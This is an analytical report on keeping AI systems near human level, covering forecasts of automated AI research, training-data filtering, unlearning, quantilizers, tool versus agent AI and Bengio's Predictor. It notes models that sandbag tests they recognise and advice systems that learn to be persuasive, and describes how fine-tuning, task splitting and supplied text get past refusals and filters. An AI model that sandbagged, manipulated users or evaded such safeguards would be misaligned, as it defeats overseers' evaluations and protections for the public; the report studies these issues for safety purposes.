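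Anthropic acknowledges that choosing which problems to work on is still a human strength. It argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from small improvements rather than rare new ideas. By Amdahl's law, if people kept only the 5 percent of research that sets its direction and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster. Experiments take computing time, so the actual speedup would be smaller.

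The fourfold gain in productivity comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument in that report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. The survey may therefore overstate the present effect, but waiting for full automation before looking for an acceleration could mean noticing it too late.

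OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how much compute OpenAI devotes to the models rather than how much they contribute to its research, and the share may have been tiny at the start.

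*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that outsiders depend almost entirely on figures that companies choose to release. It concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. That seems right, because switching between two published growth rates reverses the conclusion of the best available calculation.

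### How long the interval might last

Most forecasts are about when some kind of AI will arrive, not how long AI would stay between human level and superintelligence. One of the few surveys on that interval dates from 2012 and 2013, when Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked researchers to assume that a machine could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers then estimated how soon a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

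These answers predate modern language models. The question also used a lower upper threshold than this report does, since a machine only had to outperform individuals rather than large groups of experts. The same people would presumably have expected a longer interval if asked about this report's threshold.

More recent forecasts bear on the interval indirectly. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. Such an acceleration would make a short interval more likely, but the forecast isn't conditional on human-level AI having been built.

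In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast is about when such a system will arrive, not how quickly its successors will improve. For many generations, each successor could be only slightly better than the system that built it.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive in two to three years but might take 10 to 20. He considers current models still below human level in important respects. On his faster forecast, AI would therefore go from human level to superintelligence in less than three years.

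Any estimate of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence also depends on how human level is defined. If AI counts as human-level only when its weakest important skill reaches the human median, most of its other skills will already be far above the median, and the remaining distance to superintelligence may be short. If AI only has to match people at a few valuable jobs, the interval could last many years. For tasks that are easy to divide and check, there might be almost no interval, because a developer could start a hundred thousand copies on the day training ended.

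## How a developer can limit what a model is able to do

If neither imitation nor the difficulty of AI research keeps systems near human level, a developer who wants them to stay there has to impose a limit. In *Superintelligence*, which predates today's language models, Bostrom called this stunting, which means running a system on slow hardware, giving it little memory or keeping information from it. He thought a lightly stunted system might find a way to make itself smarter, while a heavily stunted one would be just another piece of software. Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy (2018) described a similar plan, "artificial stupidity", in which developers cap a machine's computing power and memory and build in some human biases.

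Developers now have more precise methods for limiting what a model can do. They can make it ignorant of a particular subject fairly reliably, but keeping its general ability at a chosen level is much harder.

### Unable, unwilling or prevented

Suppose a chatbot gives no useful answer when a user asks how to make a virus more infectious. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, or a filter outside the model may block its answer. These cases look much the same to the user, but only the lack of knowledge is a capability limit in the strict sense.

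*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse without it. The operator's software writes the marker in a place that users can't reach, and a user who pastes it into a question still gets a refusal. The operator can therefore easily give trusted researchers access to the hazardous answers. But the model keeps all its knowledge, and anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could write the marker themselves.

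To deny a system the means to act, developers usually run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which it can't reach the internet or other people's files. In Aguirre's terms, this limits the system's autonomy but not its generality or intelligence. The sandbox works as long as the system can't find a gap in it, and more capable systems are better at finding gaps.

The difference matters most when somebody changes the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back. EleutherAI's post about the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, adds that suppressing knowledge could work only where people use the model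 through an interface that its developer monitors. A refusal is therefore very weak protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

### Smaller models and less training

The simplest real limit is to train less. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Halving both cuts the computation to a quarter.

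The drawback is that all of the model's abilities decline together, including the ones nobody was worried about. This makes little difference for many uses, because people often ask chatbots for simple facts or summaries that a much weaker model can supply, but it is a serious loss for someone who wants help with an unsolved problem in medicine.

A small model stays weak until somebody trains it further, but a limit stated as an amount of computation restricts ability less every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years the same computation will do what used to take 27 times as much. A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, so its size is a less reliable guide to its ability than it seems. And a user can sometimes split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, then use a strong model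 that would have refused the whole task for the hard pieces and a weak model that refuses nothing for the rest.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer worried about one subject can remove it from a model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology relevant to weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but goes along with dangerous knowledge.

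The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92 percent of the documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then identify which of the flagged documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

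The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they filtered the data using only the list of terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. For a third, they used the same filter in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 5 percent of the documents.

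Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, when random guessing should score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

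O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. The best methods applied after training had failed with less than a tenth as much of this text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which a company might do for innocent reasons, did not restore the knowledge either.

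That is a big improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of what the models had learned from, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think an attacker's real obstacle would be finding good text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

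The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it was provided to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could see the abstract. An agent that can search the web would therefore get around the filter whenever the information is easy to find, although a person could have found it too. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this by giving only trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing material.

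All of this evidence comes from models that needed about $2\times10^{22}$ operations to train, some 20,000 times fewer than the training run assumed in the earlier estimate of how many copies a developer could run. Filtering may work better at larger scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford (2026) on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more for larger models. The paper studies the open question of whether this also holds for protein models by measuring how much computation it takes to recover the lost ability. This seems a better measure of how lasting a limit is than a test score, since it shows how hard the limit is to undo.

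Filtering removes useful ability because the same facts serve vaccine research and weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that, for such knowledge, what the model shows its users matters rather than what it knows, which makes filtering hard to get right. It still argues for filtering because safeguards added later are so unreliable. It also finds that a developer could retrain the model on the filtered subject at reasonable cost, while doing so would be quite expensive for an attacker.

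Filtering toxic text out of the training data does not reliably make a model harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies. This distinction is the most important point for a limit at human level because, if they are right, filtering would also fail to remove general skills. Almost any text about people shows somebody planning, persuading or solving a problem, so filtering by a list of terms could not remove those abilities and still leave enough text to train on.

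### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means suppressing an ability in a finished model, which is far cheaper than training a new one. One of the best-performing methods, circuit breaking, adds a small number of trainable weights at several depths of the network. These weights are trained to keep the network's internal activity the same on harmless text, while making its activity on harmful text as unrelated as possible to what it was before. The model then has great difficulty using the harmful material.

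O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo unlearning and similar existing safeguards. At the speed of their own attack, 300 steps would take about half an hour. In their tests, even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wanted to keep, and some attempts to make it more durable left models writing less fluently.

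Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using harmful information in a text they had just read. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. None of the models held up when attackers fine-tuned them and then supplied the relevant text with each question.

The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because even false biology made the models better at guessing what a biology answer looks like.

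*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method between filtering and unlearning. During training, the method confines knowledge of the unwanted subject to a small set of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. A single training run then yields two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The evidence is still limited because the test models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the paper relies on how well they predicted text about the subject. According to the paper, a user could probably get around the deletion by supplying the missing information, as with filtering.

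### Limiting computation at answer time

An operator can lower a model's ability by limiting how long it reasons and how many attempts it makes at each question. This barely affects its answers to easy questions, so ordinary users lose much less than they would with a smaller model. The operator can also set different limits for different users.

Limiting how many attempts a model makes per request restricts the service but leaves the model's ability intact, so anyone who runs the weights can change the limit. Users of the service can often get around it too, by sending many separate requests to make up for the attempts the operator withheld. This only helps users who can recognise the right answer, but they can do so in much of programming and mathematics. To be effective, the limit would have to apply to everything a user does over weeks, including through other accounts.

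### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2015, limits how hard a system pursues its goal, whereas the methods so far limit what a model knows or how long it can think. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a competent person might do, and ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal. Then it picks at random from the best fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action.

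If the trusted distribution gives action $a$ the probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. It is zero for actions outside the top fraction. For any harm $C(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[C]$$

so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be with the trusted person in charge.

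Suppose one in a million of a careful trader's decisions would set off a market crash, and a system has the goal of making money. In the worst case, these decisions are all extremely profitable and fall within the top 1 percent. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$, which picks at random from that top 1 percent, then makes one of them with a probability of $0.000001/0.01$, or one in ten thousand. A system that always took the most profitable action would cause the crash every time. The quantilizer's guarantee is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows in advance which decisions are dangerous.

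The same bound limits ability. Choosing from the top 1 percent of what a person might do is roughly like taking the best of 100 attempts by that person. The result can be clearly better than the person's usual work, but it is far from superintelligence.

Both the guarantee and the limit weaken when the system makes many separate choices. If each of the system's choices has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a crash, 10,000 independent choices have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one, compared with 1 percent for the human trader. The risk grows much more if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a crash takes three particular trades in a row, and the human makes each of them 1 percent of the time. The human has a one in a million chance of making all three. If each trade looks like the best available when its turn comes, it makes up the whole top 1 percent, and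 the quantilizer is certain to make all three.

| Separate choices, each with $q=0.01$ | How much likelier one particular sequence can become |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times |
| 3 | 1,000,000 times |

A developer could avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans. The factor of 100 would then apply to the whole plan, however many steps it has. But the improvement would shrink, because the system would get only the best of 100 human attempts at the whole job instead of the best of 100 at every step. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when the trusted actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

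The proof relies on another assumption, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines. Divide the true value of an action into the stated goal $U$ and hidden effects that the designer left out. If the hidden effects are never beneficial, and they cost at most $k$ on average when people act, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

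Lowering $q$ is worthwhile only if the gain on the stated goal is larger than the increase in the possible hidden loss. With $k=0.01$, lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that possible loss from 0.1 to 1.

But human actions can also have large hidden benefits, which could offset large hidden harms on average, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the person has any guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weakest for fully general, autonomous systems, which most need one. According to *when to use quantilization*, their tasks should be modeled as having such effects, since side effects can spread in ways nobody can trace.

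Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He set up three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. In one, a jumping robot earns reward for leaning forward when it is supposed to move forward. Systems trained only to maximise the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer did much better than simply imitating the human players only in the robot task, with $q=0.01$. In the other two tasks, it did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey had recordings of 380 pinball games, so the best 1 percent is about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

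A real quantilizer would also need a trusted distribution to start from, which in practice would be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues showed that such a model gives some probability to things no person would do, and a quantilizer multiplies that probability by up to $1/q$.

### Whether a developer can aim at human level

To stop at human level on purpose, a developer has to know where human level is and when a model has reached it. Training gives developers very little control over the level a model reaches. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) emphasise that a model's abilities all come from the same process and that developers discover them afterwards. They contrast this with an aircraft, which engineers build to a specification and test against it.

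Training also raises many abilities at once, but to different levels. In the earlier example of jaggedness, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on visual puzzles. If less training had lowered both scores equally until the mathematics score was average, the visual score would be 1.82 standard deviations below average, worse than about 97 percent of people if scores follow a normal curve. Skills don't actually fall by equal amounts, but capping the strongest skill at human level will usually leave a system well below that level in others. Capping the average across skills would let some rise far above human level.

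Before training, a developer can only forecast how capable a model will be. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that algorithms three times as efficient as expected would add about 7 points to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is nearly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year later. Pausing training to test the model would reduce the forecast error, and a developer who took the limit seriously would surely do so.

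Guessing can make a test score too high, as WMDP-Bio shows, but a score that is too low is more dangerous for safety. The testers may not have found the right prompt, or the model may recognise a test and do worse than it could. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a determined person could get out of a model. A claim that a model is unable to do something is convincing only if people with enough time, money and data have tried hard to make the model do it. Fine-tuning is especially useful here because it can reveal an ability that the model hides.

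Even a correct result applies only to the system as tested. Lee and colleagues point out that risks change when somebody fine-tunes a model or adds scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Longer reasoning also changes the risks. A company may also update its model without notifying those who build on it.

A developer who wants to stay below a limit therefore has to stop well short of it. How far short depends on errors that nobody has measured well. Suppose, for example, that the forecast of a model's ability could be wrong by a factor of 3 in effective compute, that testing could miss another factor of 3, and that later tools and longer reasoning could add a factor of 5. In the worst case these multiply to 45, so the developer should train with about one forty-fifth of the effective compute that it expects to reach the limit. If effective compute grows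 tenfold a year, that is a delay of about 20 months.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, identifies better measurement as a way to reduce the need for large safety margins. With smaller margins, a developer would give up much less capability to keep a model under a limit. Some margin would still be necessary because tests run before a model's release can't include tools built afterward. A company that keeps its weights private can test again whenever a new tool appears and restrict the model if necessary. It can't restrict copies of a model whose weights it has published, so an open-weight model needs a larger margin from the start.

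## Narrow systems and tools that do not act

A developer who cannot keep a general model at human level could instead build systems that each do only a few tasks, or systems that answer questions but take no action. Discussions of "tool AI" often combine these restrictions, but a system can have either one without the other.

| | Answers on request | Acts without approval for each step |
|---|---|---|
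| A few tasks | AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape | A driverless taxi steers through traffic |
| Most cognitive tasks | A chatbot without tools answers a question | A general agent runs a long project |

A driverless taxi constantly makes decisions without human approval, but it can't write a letter. A chatbot without tools can discuss tax law and chemistry, but its answers change nothing until somebody acts on them. Neither a narrow range of tasks nor an inability to act limits how skilled a system can be at what it does.

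### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

The version that Jumper and colleagues described in 2021 also looks up related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues and outputs positions for the atoms, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

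DeepMind trained the network on protein shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades and stored in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the network's predictions and the measured shapes. The developers also trained the network on its own most reliable predictions for proteins whose shapes nobody had measured.

AlphaFold could far exceed human skill without reinforcement learning because it learned from measurements of nature rather than people's attempts at the task. Human skill doesn't limit systems trained this way, but they need a large collection of reliable measurements, which few fields have.

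AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, does little besides predict protein shapes. It doesn't choose which protein to study or design experiments, and it predicts poorly how a protein moves. DeepMind needed a new version, AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, to predict how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules.

### The argument for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) use AlphaFold as a prime example of what a developer gains by concentrating on one task. They argue that even human intelligence isn't general, because people are good at what evolution required of them and bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better.

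One proposal is to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". SAI could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task, rather than by how many tasks it can already do.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation partly because a fixed amount of computing power achieves more on one task than on many. Tasks that share a network can also compete for its weights, which makes the network worse at them. Some large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their weights, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as an admission that specialisation works.

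They also rely on a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem. Take every possible string of ten zeros and ones, and any rule that guesses the tenth digit from the first nine. For each set of nine opening digits, one string ends in 0 and one ends in 1, so the rule is right for exactly half of the strings. A clever rule does no better than a stupid one. More generally, for any two learning algorithms $a$ and $b$,

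$$\sum_{f}\text{error}(a,f)=\sum_{f}\text{error}(b,f)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function $f$ that the algorithms might have to learn, and the error counts only cases outside the training data.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that is best at every conceivable task. It provides little evidence about whether a specialist will beat a general model at law or medicine, because the tasks people care about are not a random sample of those tasks. They draw on language, arithmetic, and an understanding of cause and effect, so a model that has learned these for one task can use them in the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

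They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from training on proteins alone.

### Whether general models replace specialised ones

General models have largely replaced narrow ones in text work. Developers used to build separate programs to translate, to summarise and to judge whether a review was favourable, but one language model now does all three.

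A general model also surpassed specialized systems in competition mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which it had built for mathematics. A year later, a version of its general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language. However, DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematics, which is a fair argument in favor of specialization.

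The advantage of specialized systems over general models seems most secure where the data are not text, as with protein structures, or where a program must search a huge number of positions quickly, as in chess. In law, Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the company's own system answered all 200 questions from a bar exam correctly, while the three general models each missed 13 to 23. This is weak evidence, because the company tested its own product and the general models still got at least 88 percent right.

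Many specialised products are built on general models, and adapting one appears to cost little once somebody else has paid to develop it. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes how a team of no more than three dozen people developed the company's own family of models in three months. They further trained two openly available Qwen models, using at most 368 chips at a time.

For anyone who wants to limit capability, how a model became narrow matters more than which kind of model scores higher. Further training rarely removes the abilities a model already has, so a legal assistant made by further training a general model is narrow mainly in what people use it for. AlphaFold is narrow because it learned only to predict the structures of proteins and other molecules.

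### General services from many specialised systems

Specialised systems would have to cover an enormous range of work to replace a general one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to do this, called comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or recognising speech. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others.

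The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. A client describes what she wants, and the development service interprets the request, suggests a design and asks her about anything unclear. It then builds and tests the new system, monitors it in use and upgrades it. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. The products include agents, but the collection doesn't need one at its centre.

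Drexler thinks that a bounded task can be safe even if the system doing it knows a great deal. A translation system with superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would translate better, and its task would still end once it had produced the text. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for translation.

An earlier plan, from Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, restricts knowledge as well. It assumes that somebody already has an AI system capable of improving itself without limit:

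1. The developer has this system write the smallest program that can still learn as well as the original. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the program leaves them out.
2. The developer teaches copies of the program one field each and controls everything they receive.
3. After a task, the developer can restore a saved copy, so that the specialist keeps nothing from the work.

One of Drexler's examples is a superintelligent system that designs hypersonic aircraft but knows nothing about language or politics. He concedes that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what such a learner could infer about the world from informal material. For instance, a set of engineering problems from a real company might reveal a lot about the people who wrote them.

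A larger difficulty is that narrow tools can be combined into a general agent, and Drexler himself warns that people could build risky systems from safe components. Suppose one service breaks a goal into tasks, another finds or builds a specialist for each task, and a third acts on the results and reports what happened. A short program that passes outputs between these narrow services in a loop would turn them into a general agent.

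Drexler expects people to have little reason to build such agents, because development services could already supply whatever an agent would. That seems right for a company that wants an aircraft designed, but less convincing for someone who wants a system to make money without supervision. Drexler also recognises that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in the whole collection of services needs further study.

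### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) proposes limiting the combination of abilities that a system has. Mateusz conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks zone" of systems whose combined abilities are enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. Such systems would be very strong in some areas and deliberately weak in others.

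Unlike a pure tool, a bounded system may act on its own within its domain. Its developer has to establish how large its effects could be inside the domain and outside it, and how reliably people could interrupt it in each case. The less certain the limit on its effects, the more reliable the means of stopping it must be. These examples come from the proposal:

| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it must lack |
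|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that finds and tests drugs | Reading the literature, designing experiments | Modelling human psychology well, copying itself to other computers |
| Programming agent | Writing and testing software | Inserting hidden weaknesses, improving itself |
| Surgical planner | Making plans that protect the patient's organs | Exploiting flaws in the simulation that checks its plans |

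The entry for the programming agent shows how hard it can be to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. A programmer who can recognise a security weakness well enough to avoid it can also write one. Mythos Preview's ability to find thousands of vulnerabilities is as useful for attacking software as for repairing it. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and thinks such domains are common.

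Some narrow systems are dangerous because of a single skill. Chemists use programs that estimate how poisonous a molecule is so that they can avoid poisons, but somebody could reverse the score and use the same program to find poisons. Making the program even narrower or removing its ability to act wouldn't help, because the danger lies in the one thing it does well.

Mateusz counts AlphaFold as a proof of concept for Bounded AI because it removes a bottleneck in biology and couldn't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. That judgement wouldn't automatically cover a laboratory system that used AlphaFold's predictions to choose, make and test new proteins, because the larger system could do more than AlphaFold alone.

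Mateusz's evidence that AI systems naturally develop some abilities without others has weakened. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, so broad knowledge had not yet led to mastery across tasks. The gaps between abilities are much smaller in late-2026 models. Mateusz allowed for this possibility and suggested that developers might have to shape abilities deliberately, for example by filtering the training data.

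The conjecture is probably true of some domains, including protein structure. It is much less certain that such domains contain most of the benefits of superintelligence. Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists, and excludes domains that carry large dangers and are poorly understood. One of these is AI safety research, where a bounded system could only take on subtasks that people can check.

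### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

The best-known argument for restricting only an AI's ability to act comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he criticised the institute now called MIRI for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. He thought a tool was more likely and much safer.

An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the main alternatives, and a person decides what to do. Google Maps works as a tool when it suggests a route. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in almost any software, so they could choose to build a tool. The tool might misunderstand a question, but it would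 have no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anyone.

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools, for two reasons. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and may choose badly. An agent can also become more intelligent, because learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which data to collect, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking. A system trained to make these choices well will outperform one that follows a fixed procedure. Companies will therefore have strong reasons to turn their tools into agents.

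People can easily underestimate how much waiting for human approval slows a job. If a job takes 1,000 steps and the software needs one second for each, an agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person must also spend 30 seconds reading and approving each step, the job takes more than eight and a half hours.

Tool AI is also hard to define, which Mateusz lists among the main objections to it. A developer could let the user approve a whole plan with one click, or approve all future plans in advance. The product would still technically wait for permission, but it would behave like an agent.

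Events since 2016 mostly support Gwern's economic argument. Programs that suggested lines of code have become agents that write and test whole features, and at Anthropic human review is now the constraint. The evidence on learning is more mixed. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, a model that learned by carrying out searches answered more questions correctly than one that imitated expert searches. This is a reason to let a model act during training, in a closed environment, but it doesn't show that the finished product has to act. A program that learned chess by playing millions of games can still be useful for suggesting moves.

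Karnofsky's separation is also weak when a plan is too complicated for the user to check. She then approves it on trust, and the tool's advice has almost the same effect as an agent's action. Training can make this worse if developers reward a system for how things turn out after it gives advice. The system may learn to be persuasive, because advice has no effect when the user ignores it. Drexler suggests optimising advice for the results it would have if the user followed it, which removes the reward for persuasion.

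### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a system, which he calls Scientist AI, that has no goals even when it is highly capable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe and defend its central part, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that current models acquire goals nobody specified, both by imitating people, who have goals, and through reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the people judging it.

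Given a context $x$, the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement $y$ is true. Training pushes this estimate towards

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

where $P_0$ stands for the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting point and the same evidence.

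The dataset separates facts from claims. If a website carries the claim that a drug cures cancer, the dataset records only that the claim appeared there on a certain date. Measurements, completed computations and proven statements can appear as facts. During training, a second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain the record. One must be that the drug cures cancer, and another might be that the website sells the drug. The Predictor estimates the probability of each.

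A user can therefore ask whether the drug works rather than what people would write about it. This addresses a danger of ordinary text predictors, which might respond to a request for outstanding work by producing what a hostile AI would write. In this system, such text would count as a claim from an unreliable source.

Training also has to be "consequence-invariant". It may penalise the Predictor for bad forecasts, but it must never favour one version because of what happened after people used its forecasts. This means the developer can't choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release. The developer may still add what happened to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary evidence.

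The reason for this rule is that forecasts can make themselves true. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets its chance of moving right, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast between those limits is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what to predict. A forecaster with a goal could walk the marker to position 10 by always predicting a move in that direction. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image positions alike:

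$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z)$$

Here $z$ is the marker's position and $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. Any pull towards 10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other, so the Predictor can't steer the marker to 10 from every starting position. It could still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. How much protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has.

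### The safety argument and its assumptions

Before releasing an answer, a separate program called the guardrail asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out ($p_1$) and if it doesn't ($p_0$). It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

reaches a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, a single answer can raise the odds of harm by about 10 percent. If 100 answers each did so and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, from one in a million to roughly one in 45. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up. Their argument assumes that the total stays within bounds, which somebody would have to check for each real use.

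The guardrail fails if the Predictor itself underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded use would raise the risk above a chosen level, and they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

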